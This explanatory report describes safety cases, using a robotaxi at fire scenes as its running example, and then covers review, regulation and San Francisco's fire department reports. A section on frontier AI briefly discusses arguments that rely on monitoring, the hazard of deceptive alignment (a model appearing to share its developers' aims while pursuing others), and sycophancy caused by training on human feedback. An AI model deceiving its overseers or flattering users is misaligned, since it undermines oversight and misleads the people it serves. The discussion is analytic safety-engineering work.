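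## Writing the safety case

A safety case explains why test results are evidence that a system is acceptably safe, so that other people can check the reasoning. Even if the taxi has stopped short of every hose on the test track, the results alone do not show that the fleet is acceptably safe at fires. The safety case also has to explain why the track resembles the city's streets and why these were the right tests.

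The British nuclear industry adopted the first safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects them with a change in regulation, in which regulators began to set goals and left companies to work out and justify how to meet them. This approach suits a technology that changes faster than regulators can rewrite the rules, but a lot then depends on the quality of the company's argument.

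### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the taxi stops short of fire hoses". Evidence is a test report, an analysis or a service record that bears on the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Without the argument, a reader can't tell why 299 successful runs on a track suggest that the taxi will also stop in a street full of parked cars.

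Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s as a way of drawing such arguments. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its main elements:

| Element | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Goal | A claim |
| Strategy | The way the argument divides a goal into smaller goals |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence |
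| Context | A condition or definition that the claim depends on |
| Assumption | A statement that the argument relies on without proving it |

The writer starts with one broad goal and divides it until each part is small enough for evidence to support directly. A diamond marks a goal that still needs work. A black square marks a point where the writer explains, in a separate argument, how confident the reader should be. For example, the main argument might be that the taxi deals with every hazard on the list, and the writer would use the separate argument to explain why the list is good enough.

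### The argument for the street with the fire

A small argument for the taxi might look like this, with invented test results:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal G1 | The fleet is acceptably safe at fire scenes in the city |
| Context C1 | Mapped streets, up to 40 mph, day or night, no snow |
| Context C2 | "Acceptably safe" means within limits that the company and the fire service have agreed in writing |
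| Strategy | Argue that the taxi keeps clear of the crew's work, that the crew can get it moved if it does not, and that the team has not missed an important hazard |
| Goal G2 | The taxi stops short of hoses and people, and outside the lane that a second engine needs |
| Solution for G2 | 299 closed-course runs at night and in smoke, with wet and dry hoses, and no failures |
| Goal G3 | Within 90 seconds of the commander's call, the taxi has left the lane or the commander knows that it cannot |
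| Solution for G3 | 59 exercises with a fire crew and 500 simulated requests in the assistants' queue, and no failures |
| Goal G4 | The list of hazards is complete enough |
| Solution for G4 | The HAZOP and STPA records, and a log of what firefighters and remote assistants added |
| Assumption A1 | Someone at the scene is free to call the company within a minute of seeing that the taxi is in the way |

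Only fire crews can confirm A1. The engineers can time the company's response to a call, but they do not know how long a commander with people trapped upstairs would take to call. If she needs four minutes, the taxi could block the lane for five and a half, even though it passed every test of G3. A fire officer who saw A1 written next to G3 might suggest that dispatch make the call instead.

The evidence for G3 is also weaker than the evidence for G2, because 59 trials support only a failure rate below 5%, while 299 trials support a rate below 1%. The company and the fire service would have to decide in C2 whether 5% is good enough.

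The argument doesn't cover every hazard from the STPA. G2 and G3 cover the first three, but no goal covers H4, in which the taxi keeps its passenger close to fire or smoke. The taxi could stop in a good place for the crew while smoke drifts in through its vents. The team would have found this gap sooner if its strategy had been to argue over each hazard in turn. The team can now add a fifth goal about the passenger and mark it as unfinished.

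*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under specific constraints. G1 is the second kind, so the 299 runs no longer support it if the company sends its taxis out in snow.

### UL 4600, SACE and AMLAS

Published guidance can save a team from inventing the whole structure. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the current edition of UL 4600 as technology-neutral and non-prescriptive. A company has to provide claims, arguments and evidence during design and throughout the system's life, and conformance involves self-assessment and independent assessment. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), included extensive lists of prompts, and the third added examples for trucks.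 As with guide words, the team can use the prompts to remember which subjects to consider, but it still has to decide what to argue.

York's guidance supplies more of the argument ready-made. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight stages. In each stage, the team completes a pattern, a GSN argument with blanks for the details of its system. The top goal is that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". The pattern splits this goal into safety inside and outside the intended operating conditions, so the taxi company could not finish its argument just by excluding fire scenes from the operating domain.

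In SACE, the team looks for hazards by comparing the real situation with the system's model of it at each decision the system makes. In one example, a robot in a building has an object in its path. If the robot has not detected the object and drives on, it collides with it. If the robot has detected the object and stops to wait, the guidance lists a "possible obstruction hazard". A taxi team following this example would have a reason to ask whom the stopped taxi might block.

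AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a single machine-learned component, such as the taxi's hose detector. Its six stages deal with the component's role, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the testing of the trained model and its installation in the real system. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a detector that could recognise a stop sign correctly but place it on the motorway when it applies only to the exit. The car might then brake in fast traffic. A good average score for recognising signs would not rule this out, so the team has to work out which errors are dangerous in this particular car.

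Habli and colleagues describe a wildfire-detection satellite that shows more clearly how a hazard becomes a software requirement. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the system had to locate fires to within 200 metres, report them within three hours of their start and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captured. Another hazard is that crews go to a fire that does not exist, so the system had to raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averaged 52 a month. For the taxi, "stop short of hoses" might become "detect a flat, wet hose from 30 metres in 99% of night-time approaches", and the training data would then need many examples of wet hoses at night.

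| | UL 4600 | SACE | AMLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An autonomous vehicle or similar product | One autonomous system in a complex setting | One machine-learned component |
| Period covered | Design and the rest of the product's life | Development, up to deployment | Development and installation in the system |
| What the team produces | A safety case that it structures itself | Completed argument patterns from eight stages | Completed argument patterns from six stages |
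| What the team must settle elsewhere | The methods and the detailed argument | The meaning of "sufficiently safe", and the effects of a whole fleet | The safety requirements of the wider system |

The taxi company could use all three, with UL 4600 as a check on coverage, SACE for behaviour at the fire and AMLAS for the hose detector. It would still have to cover fleet-wide problems such as the backlog in the San Francisco power cut, because SACE concentrates on individual systems. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs, so one company could follow the guidance and stop after 59 runs while another continued to 299.

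### Adding fairness to the argument

SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so the argument needs another part to justify that definition. Habli and colleagues propose one in their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. It has an ethical argument at the top, which the system's safety argument, based on SACE, supports. Below that are arguments about the AI models inside the system, based on AMLAS for models that serve a specific purpose.

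The ethical argument uses four principles from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. Its central claim is that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are "equitable across all affected stakeholders". Two supporting claims are easy to apply to the taxi: that no group has an unacceptable combination of roles, such as bearing risk without receiving benefit, and that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities.

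The company might argue that firefighters do benefit, because safer taxis mean fewer crashes for them to attend. The fire service could reply that the benefit is spread across the city while the delays fall on crews in narrow streets. The safety case does not settle this dispute, but if the company had to write down who gains and who bears the risk, it could not use the fleet's average to conceal the dispute.

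Habli and colleagues want affected stakeholders "or their representatives (e.g. regulators)" to understand and accept the trade-offs. Allowing representatives is practical because no company can ask every resident, but it also lets a company treat a permit as proof that residents accepted the risk, even if the regulator never asked them. A careful safety case would name each group's representative and explain why they can speak for the group.

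Ethical principles are also hard to turn into testable requirements, and Habli and colleagues say that few practical methods exist. They illustrate one possible approach with a robot that helps people dress at home and can also control the curtains, heating and lighting, and contact a support team. One requirement might be that the robot closes the curtains before it helps someone undress. This would need an exception for users who want them open, and someone would also have to decide what the support team may see.

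### Where engagement enters the argument

In the taxi's safety case, engagement could support the claim that the hazard list is complete enough (G4), the definition of "acceptably safe" (C2), or a claim that the company has distributed risks and benefits fairly. Each of these needs a different record.

A useful hazard list records what each group found before it saw the other's work, so that the overlap can be used to estimate how many hazards both missed. Suppose the engineers list 40 hazards and the fire crews separately list 20, with 16 on both lists. The crews found 16 of the engineers' 40, or 40%. If they found the same share of all hazards, the total would be 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50. The two lists together contain 44, which suggests about six are missing. If only eight hazards were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 100, with 48 missing.

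If two groups list hazards separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many hazards both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method probably underestimates the number of missed hazards, because both groups tend to notice the obvious ones, which increases the overlap. It can still show a team that its list is far from complete, but only if someone kept the two lists separate.

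Hawkins and colleagues recommend that "a range of experienced stakeholders" review the operating scenarios, and suggest an independent review by a qualified and experienced person as one way to check the hazards. A fire officer would fit either description, but a resident who knows that the street has room for only one car on bin day might not. The safety case should therefore state what kind of experience each reviewer had.

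The record for the definition of "acceptably safe" has to include any conditions that people attached to their agreement. Station officers might accept 90 seconds on streets with a second way in but ask for 45 seconds on dead ends. C2 would then need both limits, and the 59 exercises would no longer support G3 on dead ends unless the taxi had also met the 45-second limit. SACE's top-level pattern has a place for a separate argument that the definition of "sufficiently safe" is acceptable, and the officers' conditions belong there.

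A claim about fairness needs evidence of what each group received or gave up. If the fire service asked the company to pay for the time crews spend moving taxis, and the company agreed, the safety case could cite the agreement and the first payments. If the company refused, it should give its reasons and say which group now bears the cost.

The sentence "we consulted stakeholders" supports none of these claims, because it would be true whether the fire crews approved the design, found ten new hazards that the company ignored, or asked the company not to launch. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know what participants said and what the company changed. The log of comments from the scoping stage can provide this information if each entry identifies the goal, context or assumption it affected.

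### What companies have published

Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks publish much more about how they build their safety cases than about the finished arguments. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for creating claims and finding evidence, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed an industry best practice and an international standard. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has an orderly process, but the announcement contains no claims or test results from the safety case itself, so an outsider still cannot check whether the taxis are safe near a fire.

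TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, including a site visit of several days, and found that it followed the industry's best practice. Waymo published this result in November 2025. The following month, the San Francisco power cut produced more requests than Waymo's assistants could answer promptly. The audit may still have been accurate, since a programme can follow best practice and be unprepared for a city-wide outage. A safety case that cited the audit as evidence for G3 would need a separate test of the queue under heavy load.

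In June 2025, Waymo also published an account of how it decides that its cars are ready for deployment. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) reports that the account describes the governance structure behind those decisions, and that Waymo said no self-driving company had shared as much detail about this process. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo asked California's Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for a larger operating domain. Such a plan is a good place to look for evidence on H4, the passenger near smoke, but a fire service would also want the argument about hoses and blocked lanes.

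Aurora, the driverless-truck company, has published its Safety Case Framework, which sets out the structure of its argument. Aurora says it was for years the only company to have published one. Before it began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston, Aurora committed to completing the safety case for that route. Aurora (2025) organised its driverless safety report around five principles, in line with the framework, and the report addresses 12 safety topics that NHTSA encourages developers to cover. In early 2026 the company hired Edge Case, a safety firm, to evaluate the safety case. Aurora's safety chief said in a Business Wire announcement that the firm had reviewed the case itself against industry standards, which goes further than auditing the process. The public still has to rely on a summary from Aurora, which hired the reviewer.

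Motional (2026) published a voluntary self-assessment with sections on the organisation, the vehicle and its operation. It describes how the technology works and the principles that define safe driving in the company's current domain. A self-assessment is not a safety case, but a fire service can use one to learn what the company intends the car to do.

None of these documents contains a completed argument with the evidence for every claim, so an outsider cannot see what the companies assume about fire crews or how many test runs they considered enough. Anyone assessing G3 would also want to know how often the companies' remote assistants step in, a figure the companies withheld from Senator Markey.

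Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. A list of objects that the sensors detect poorly could help competitors or people who want to stop the cars. These reasons apply less to an assumption like A1, which reveals nothing about the technology. A company could publish its assumptions about other people's behaviour and show the supporting test results to the fire service in confidence.

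### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI have borrowed the safety case for systems with no fixed setting or task. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out 16 arguments a developer might use to show that a powerful model is safe to deploy. It rates each one on whether developers could make it soon, how much confidence it could provide and whether it would still work for much more capable systems. No argument received full marks on all three. The highest-rated were monitoring, externalised reasoning (a model works through a problem in text that others can check) and testbeds (trials on comparable systems).

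The UK's AI Security Institute began researching safety cases in 2024 and has since produced templates and sketches. One sets out an argument that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. Habli and colleagues point out that such arguments usually consider a model's capabilities apart from any particular use. A model containing information about dangerous pathogens causes harm only if someone with the intent and resources to do harm uses it, so they want the argument to include the people and systems around the model. Experts disagree about how much safety cases will influence companies, according to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, although writing one forces researchers to state their assumptions.

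In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that this work has departed from established safety practice. They argue that developers who cite the record of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power to justify using them also need to adopt the methods behind that record. All three work at the University of York, which developed the notation they recommend, but their specific criticisms do not depend on it.

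Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise frontier safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A developer that tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has a weaker case than one that can also explain how it chose the training data and methods. They also criticise a template that places evidence directly under the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument to connect the two. The taxi's 299 track runs need a similar argument to connect them to safety on the city's streets.

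To show an alternative, they sketch a GSN argument that a frontier model does not lead to catastrophe. It covers two hazardous events. In one, the model helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the other, deceptive alignment, the model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the argument has separate goals for development, deployment and post-deployment, with evidence under each.

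Clymer and colleagues limit their framework to catastrophes, with harm on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which hazards count, and whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause that much harm. A threshold helps a developer focus on irreversible harm, but it leaves out people whom a model harms in smaller ways, for example by reinforcing a bias. Those people have little chance to object if the developer chooses the threshold alone.

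The criticised papers had already addressed some of these points. Clymer and colleagues deliberately focused on deployment decisions, but said developers could adapt the framework for deciding whether to continue training. A 2024 paper on frontier safety cases by Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed steps across a system's whole life. Hilton and colleagues, at the AI Security Institute, treated the choice of notation and top-level claim as open problems, and proposed a separate safety case for the first phase of training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge these passages but consider them too brief, and object that separate cases for each phase would hide the connections between phases. Both sides therefore agree that development matters, and disagree mostly about how much of it a single argument should cover.

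The passages that Feakins and colleagues discuss do not settle who should choose the hazards, and the critique is inconsistent about who should accept the remaining risks. According to the critique, regulators, users and developers need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate. But in its worked example, training on human feedback makes the model less likely to give weapons advice and more inclined to flatter users and agree with them, which is called sycophancy. The "risk owner", who would be the developer here, may then accept the extra sycophancy, although the users bear it. A taxi company would do much the same if it accepted a delay to the second fire engine on behalf of the family in the burning house.

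## Reviewing and challenging the safety case

When a company accepts a risk on behalf of the family in the burning house, someone else should also check its reasoning. The reviewer might be a regulator's engineer, a hired assessor or a fire officer, and may have only a few days to judge an argument that took years to assemble.

### An order for the review

Starting with scope saves time, because a mistake there can make the rest of the document irrelevant. The main claim in the taxi's safety case, G1, is that the fleet is acceptably safe at fire scenes in the city. The reviewer should find out which software version G1 covers, because an update since the 299 track runs may have changed how the taxi treats hoses. She should also look for what G1 leaves out, such as police officers closing a lane after a crash, who use much the same hand signals as firefighters.

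The reviewer should next check the company's list of hazards. Before opening it, she should write a short list of her own, because the company's will influence what she thinks of. If the company has missed a serious hazard on her list, such as smoke drifting into a stopped taxi, it has probably missed others.

She can then test each inference, such as the one from results on the test track to safety on the city's streets, by asking whether the claim could be false even if the evidence is true.

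To judge the evidence, a reviewer needs to know who chose the tests and what counted as a failure. If the company carried out 310 test runs and excluded 11 as invalid, the reviewer should ask for the records of those 11.

Unstated assumptions are easier to find once the reviewer knows how the argument fits together. Asking what other people must do for each claim to hold also helps. The team wrote down assumption A1, that someone at the scene is free to call the company, but not the assumption that the commander has only one taxi to deal with.

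### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. "No test included two taxis" is a defeater, but "the testing may be inadequate" is too vague for the company to answer. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), in *Eliminative Argumentation*, call the three kinds rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters, respectively. In their approach, confidence grows as the team eliminates defeaters, so another favourable test adds little unless it eliminates one.

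A robotaxi company might claim that its cars yield to emergency crews. A letter from San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), written with the city's police and fire departments, provides material for two defeaters of that claim.

Evidence from police can rebut a safety case's claim that driverless cars respond correctly to police signals. Police motorcyclists and traffic officers report that the cars pull around them when they try to close a lane. When escorting dignitaries, police have had to stop a motorcycle in front of each driverless car to keep it in place. A company could answer that these were another firm's cars, or that a later software version recognises the signals. Otherwise, it should fix the software or narrow the claim. The city's letter describing these events does not name the companies or count the events, and the city was asking for stricter rules at the time.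 The reports are a good reason to test the cars with police motorcyclists, but they do not establish how often the cars fail.

The other undercuts the inference from "the taxi stopped" to "the crew can work safely". After a car overturned near a freeway ramp, San Francisco firefighters found as many as five or six driverless cars stopped close by. They could not tell from outside whether the cars would stay still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the injured. A company could have counted each of those stops as a success.

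An external light showing that the car will not move might remove this defeater, if firefighters understood it in tests. According to SFMTA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed requiring an indicator that first responders could read from outside, but dropped the requirement after industry objections. The adopted text, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires an indicator only inside the cabin.

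Defeaters can be mistaken, so the safety case should record each one with the company's answer, and the person who raised it should have a chance to reply. Unresolved defeaters should stay in the safety case, where the people deciding on the launch can see them.

### How confidence falls along an argument

Suppose the reviewer is 95% confident in each of three claims: that the taxi stops in the right place (G2), that the commander can get it moved (G3) and that the hazard list is complete enough (G4). G1 depends on all three. If the claims are independent, her confidence in all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. With ten such claims, it would be about 60%. To be 95% confident in all three, she would need to be about 98.3% confident in each.

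The claims in a safety case are rarely independent, because the same engineers often use the same track, simulator and assumptions about how fire crews behave. This matters less than one might expect when the claims must all be true. If three claims each have 95% confidence, confidence that all three are true lies between 85%, if no two can be false together, and 95%, if they are always false together.

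Dependence between failures does far more damage where a company relies on backups. Suppose the commander can reach the company by hotline, through the taxi's intercom or through dispatch, and each route fails 5% of the time. All three fail together once in 8,000 attempts if the failures are independent, but once in 20 if the routes share a mobile network whose outages cause every failure.

Doubt about a shared assumption can also weaken every claim that rests on it. If the three 95% figures apply only when the test track resembles the city's streets, and the reviewer is 80% sure that it does, she can count on only about a 69% chance that all three claims hold.

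The numbers are open to dispute. The 299 runs give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% under the test conditions, which is not the same as a 95% probability that G2 is true. G4 has no comparable test, because nobody can randomly sample unidentified hazards, so multiplying the figures combines a statistical result with a guess.

Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, reviewed more elaborate methods of calculating confidence. They found little evidence that the results were trustworthy and showed that the methods could produce implausible answers. Rough figures can still help a reviewer find the weakest claim, but a regulator would be unwise to set a pass mark of, say, 90%.

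### Setting out to prove safety

The main criticism of safety cases is that writing one encourages confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. Engineers who look for ways the system could kill someone are more likely to find them. Leveson developed STPA, a rival method, and has an interest in promoting it, but this kind of bias is well established in psychology.

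Critics often cite Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway", after some 30 years of flying, had undermined the work. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read the reports.

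Haddon-Cave nevertheless concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, so his review does not support abandoning safety cases. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to change how people approached writing them. Feakins and colleagues note that authorities including the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases.

Defenders of safety cases reply that a case written only to confirm a decision is "paper safety", a misuse of the method. They say the case should come from risk management during development, including the search for hazards. This is reasonable advice, but if defenders call every bad safety case a misuse, no accident can count against the method. Looking for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety argument, is a more practical remedy, particularly if the people looking for them gain nothing from the launch.

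The same dispute exists in frontier AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that collecting evidence about risk is what a safety case is for. They also reject a claim by Bowen and colleagues that the standard lets developers stop testing once they have one compelling case, since military practice requires reassessment until the equipment goes out of service. Their answer is convincing as a description of the standard, but a developer in a hurry could still stop testing too early, as Bowen fears.

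### Whether safety cases improve safety

Direct evidence is scarce. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed practice in six British industries. They thought safety cases could help hospitals set out their risks, but reported criticism that the documents had sometimes encouraged box-ticking. They called for further research on effectiveness and cost.

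Comparing accident rates before and after an industry adopts safety cases does not establish whether safety cases reduce accidents, because other things usually change at the same time. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. It also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and companies improved their equipment. Any of these changes could have caused a later fall in accidents.

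Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) found faulty reasoning in the real safety arguments they examined for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. This shows that review is worthwhile, though a company without a written argument may reason just as badly and give reviewers nothing to check.

Researchers could test whether looking for defeaters helps reviewers spot a bad argument. They would plant known flaws in a safety case and give it to two groups of reviewers, only one of which looks for defeaters. The trial would not measure accidents.

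### What different reviewers see and overlook

| Reviewer | What they can see | What they have reason to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Internal board | Raw logs, abandoned tests, engineers' private doubts | Problems that would delay a launch their colleagues have promised |
| Paid assessor | Whatever the contract covers, and how other clients argue | Faults that might cost them the next contract |
| Regulator | Applications and crash reports from several companies | Weak evidence they lack the staff to check, or flaws in a case they have already approved |
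| Affected people | What happens in the street, and whether assumptions about them are true | Benefits or harms to other groups |

Regulators may also have divided aims. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, wants driverless cars to stop obstructing emergency crews but is also trying to help put more of these cars on the road. Unlike an internal board, affected people have no stake in the launch date, but they seldom get to read the test records.

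A taxi company could narrow that gap by giving a fire officer the same access to its test records and incident logs as its own staff, while the fire service paid her salary. She could then examine records that an outside assessor might not know to request.

The company would probably want to redact confidential details before she published anything. It should agree to a deadline for its redactions, because a report published after the launch cannot inform the decision to launch. Her access would also depend on the company's continued agreement, which would give her some reason to avoid a quarrel.

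### Who requires a safety case

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who receives the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| California's revised rules | In force, approved in April 2026 | The DMV receives a description |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with the full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Regulations settle what companies must submit |
| UN Regulation on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force | The national approval authority |
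| US SELF DRIVE Act | Proposal, introduced in February 2026 | The federal regulator, on request |

Under the draft text in the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the safety case should show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Companies must describe the argument and the evidence, but need not submit all of the evidence, which the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* calls potentially "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts.

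A reviewer who sees only a description can check the scope and much of the reasoning, but cannot tell whether the company discarded 11 test runs. The draft also asks for specific details about remote assistance, including average and maximum delays, but lists nothing under the heading "First Responder Safety Interactions". SFMTA expects every applicant to write that its system handles these interactions safely, and wants evidence of actual performance.

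The United Kingdom's 2024 Act requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles based on the Act's benchmark of careful and competent drivers. They must consult organisations representing industry, road users and road safety. This gives the public some influence over the principles, but ministers do not have to consult on each company's application. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, had recommended that companies submit a safety case.

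Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN rules rely on both a safety case and a safety management system, meaning a company's own procedures for controlling risk. The binding text is Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs). Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, expects the rules to help make deployment possible in the UK and elsewhere. The FIA, the international motoring federation, is more cautious. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as the beginning of a framework that will need refinement, not as proof that the technology works.

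The US House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would bar companies from selling a driverless vehicle without a safety case, and would direct the regulator to require a separate one for each version of the driving system. The safety case would have to explain how the system detects and responds to emergency vehicles and personnel. Companies would have to give it to the regulator only on request.

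Smart Cities Dive reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called this "problematic" at a hearing on an earlier draft. In written testimony, Brooks (2026) objected that companies could begin commercial service without notifying the public or undergoing even a minimal federal safety evaluation.

NHTSA is working on a different approach that would require specific driving skills and test for them. Its head said in a Bloomberg interview, republished by Claims Journal, that a manufacturer should "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. Tests are easier to enforce than a safety case, but a driverless taxi could pass a standard test involving a fire engine and still fail when five taxis reach the same fire. The agency plans to ask for public comment and finish the rules before President Trump's term ends.

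### Whether the public can see or contest the case

None of these rules gives residents or fire crews a general right to read a company's full safety case. In California, the company must give local authorities written notice of the roads, hours and starting date, and the DMV must give 30 days' public notice before it approves driverless service. A manufacturer that is refused a permit can request a hearing within 60 days. This procedure is only for manufacturers, so a fire service that thinks an approval is wrong would have to write to the DMV or go to court.

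According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), robotaxi companies also need permission from California's Public Utilities Commission, and the new DMV rules do not change the commission's requirements. The commission accepts written protests against filings such as Waymo's updated passenger safety plan. A fire service could protest an expansion this way, but it may not have read the safety case it is challenging.

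Trade secrets are another obstacle. In 2021, someone requested Waymo's permit application from the DMV under California's public records law, then challenged the company's redactions. Waymo sued to keep the passages secret, and Gizmodo's *Court Lets Waymo Keep Its Secrets* reports that the company won an injunction. In Sacramento County Superior Court's *Order to Show Cause Re* (2022), the judge reasoned that disclosure could help Waymo's competitors, while nobody had shown that secrecy would cause harm in the meantime.

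The decision is a weak guide to future cases, because the DMV did not oppose the injunction and the person who wanted the records never appeared in court. A fire service could argue that secrecy puts its crews at risk. It could also request only part of a record, because the law requires officials to release any part they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. The releasable part might include assumptions such as A1.

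## Learning from reports after deployment

Assumption A1 in the safety case is that someone at the scene will be free to call the company within a minute. A fire service may discover at a fire that this is false, even if it has never read the assumption. The company needs to know when this happens, but its crash statistics won't include these cases because nothing has crashed.

### What to watch

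The taxi that delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut did not affect Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes.

Federal reporting has a similar gap. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and one such report led to the investigation in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). But this requirement doesn't cover a Waymo car that passes a stopped school bus without crashing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the form that opened the case on that problem, lists "Media Reports" under "Prompted By".

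For the taxi in the running example, the company could track these measures alongside crashes:

| What to count | Who is likely to notice first |
|---|---|
| Emergency vehicles delayed, and for how long | Fire and ambulance crews, dispatchers |
| Hoses crossed and closed scenes entered | Fire crews, police |
| Time taken to answer a commander's call and clear the lane | The commander, the company's phone logs |
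| The longest queue for remote assistants each day | The company |
| Passengers kept close to smoke | Passengers, fire crews |
| Streets where a stopped taxi leaves no room to pass | Residents |

The company's logs record problems that the software detects, but often miss situations that it misinterprets. If the taxi mistakes a hose for a speed bump, the log will show an uneventful trip over a speed bump. Once a firefighter reports the time and place, an engineer can find the recording and search other trips for similar errors.

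Some outsiders also have their own recordings. The school bus in the Austin case that the NTSB is investigating had stop-arm cameras to film vehicles that pass illegally. A school district with such cameras can count violations without relying on the taxi company.

### When a report should reopen the hazard analysis

Many reports will describe a known problem that the team is already fixing. The team should return to the hazard analysis if:

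- the event involves a hazard or a loss that is not on its list
- someone shows that an assumption is false
- the event happens again after a fix
- failures are more frequent than the safety case allows
- the company changes the software, adds a new type of road or greatly enlarges the fleet.

The team can decide in advance how frequent reports must be to reopen a claim. In the earlier invented example, the city's fire crews encountered ten taxis a day, or about 300 a month. The claim in the safety case was that the taxi fails to stop in the right place less than 1% of the time, or fewer than about three times a month on average. If the true rate were 1% and failures were independent, eight or more would occur in only about one month in 80. Eight confirmed reports in a month would be a good reason to reopen the claim.

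A low number of reports is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because crews may be too busy to report or may have stopped expecting an answer.

### San Francisco's fire reports

In December 2022, Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission for permission to run a paid driverless service throughout San Francisco. The city protested in January 2023. It wanted the companies to supply more data and the commission to approve expansion in stages that depended on performance.

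San Francisco (2023) later described the sequence in a request for the commission to rehear the case. When the city commented on the commission's draft approval, published in May 2023, it could cite 18 written fire department reports of interference with emergency work. By 7 August there were 55. *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), the slides that the fire chief and other officials presented that day, shows that about 50 reports dated from 2023.

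The city also logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds between June 2022 and June 2023, including unexpected stops, erratic driving and other traffic violations. The total covers both Waymo and Cruise, the other company then running driverless taxis in the city. It relies on reports from residents and city staff, because the companies were not required to report or even track such events. Nicholson and colleagues thought the total was probably a fraction of the true number.

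At a hearing on 7 August, Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson described driverless cars that blocked fire stations, obstructed engines on the way to emergencies, entered active scenes, and hit or nearly hit crew members and equipment, including hoses. She said firefighters could not watch a car "when we've got ladders to throw". Her deputy, Darius Luttropp, testified that most firefighters do not carry phones on emergency calls.

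His testimony directly undermines an assumption like A1, and an engineer could have learned the same thing from one visit to a fire station.

### The companies' account and the 2023 decision

Waymo told the hearing that it had counted 58 cases in which staff had to retrieve a car, with an average response time of ten minutes. The city objected that this count left out the many cases in which Waymo moved a car without sending anyone, and that Waymo had not explained when it started measuring response time. Nicholson said that a fire can double in size in one minute and that some cars had interfered with a scene for 30 minutes.

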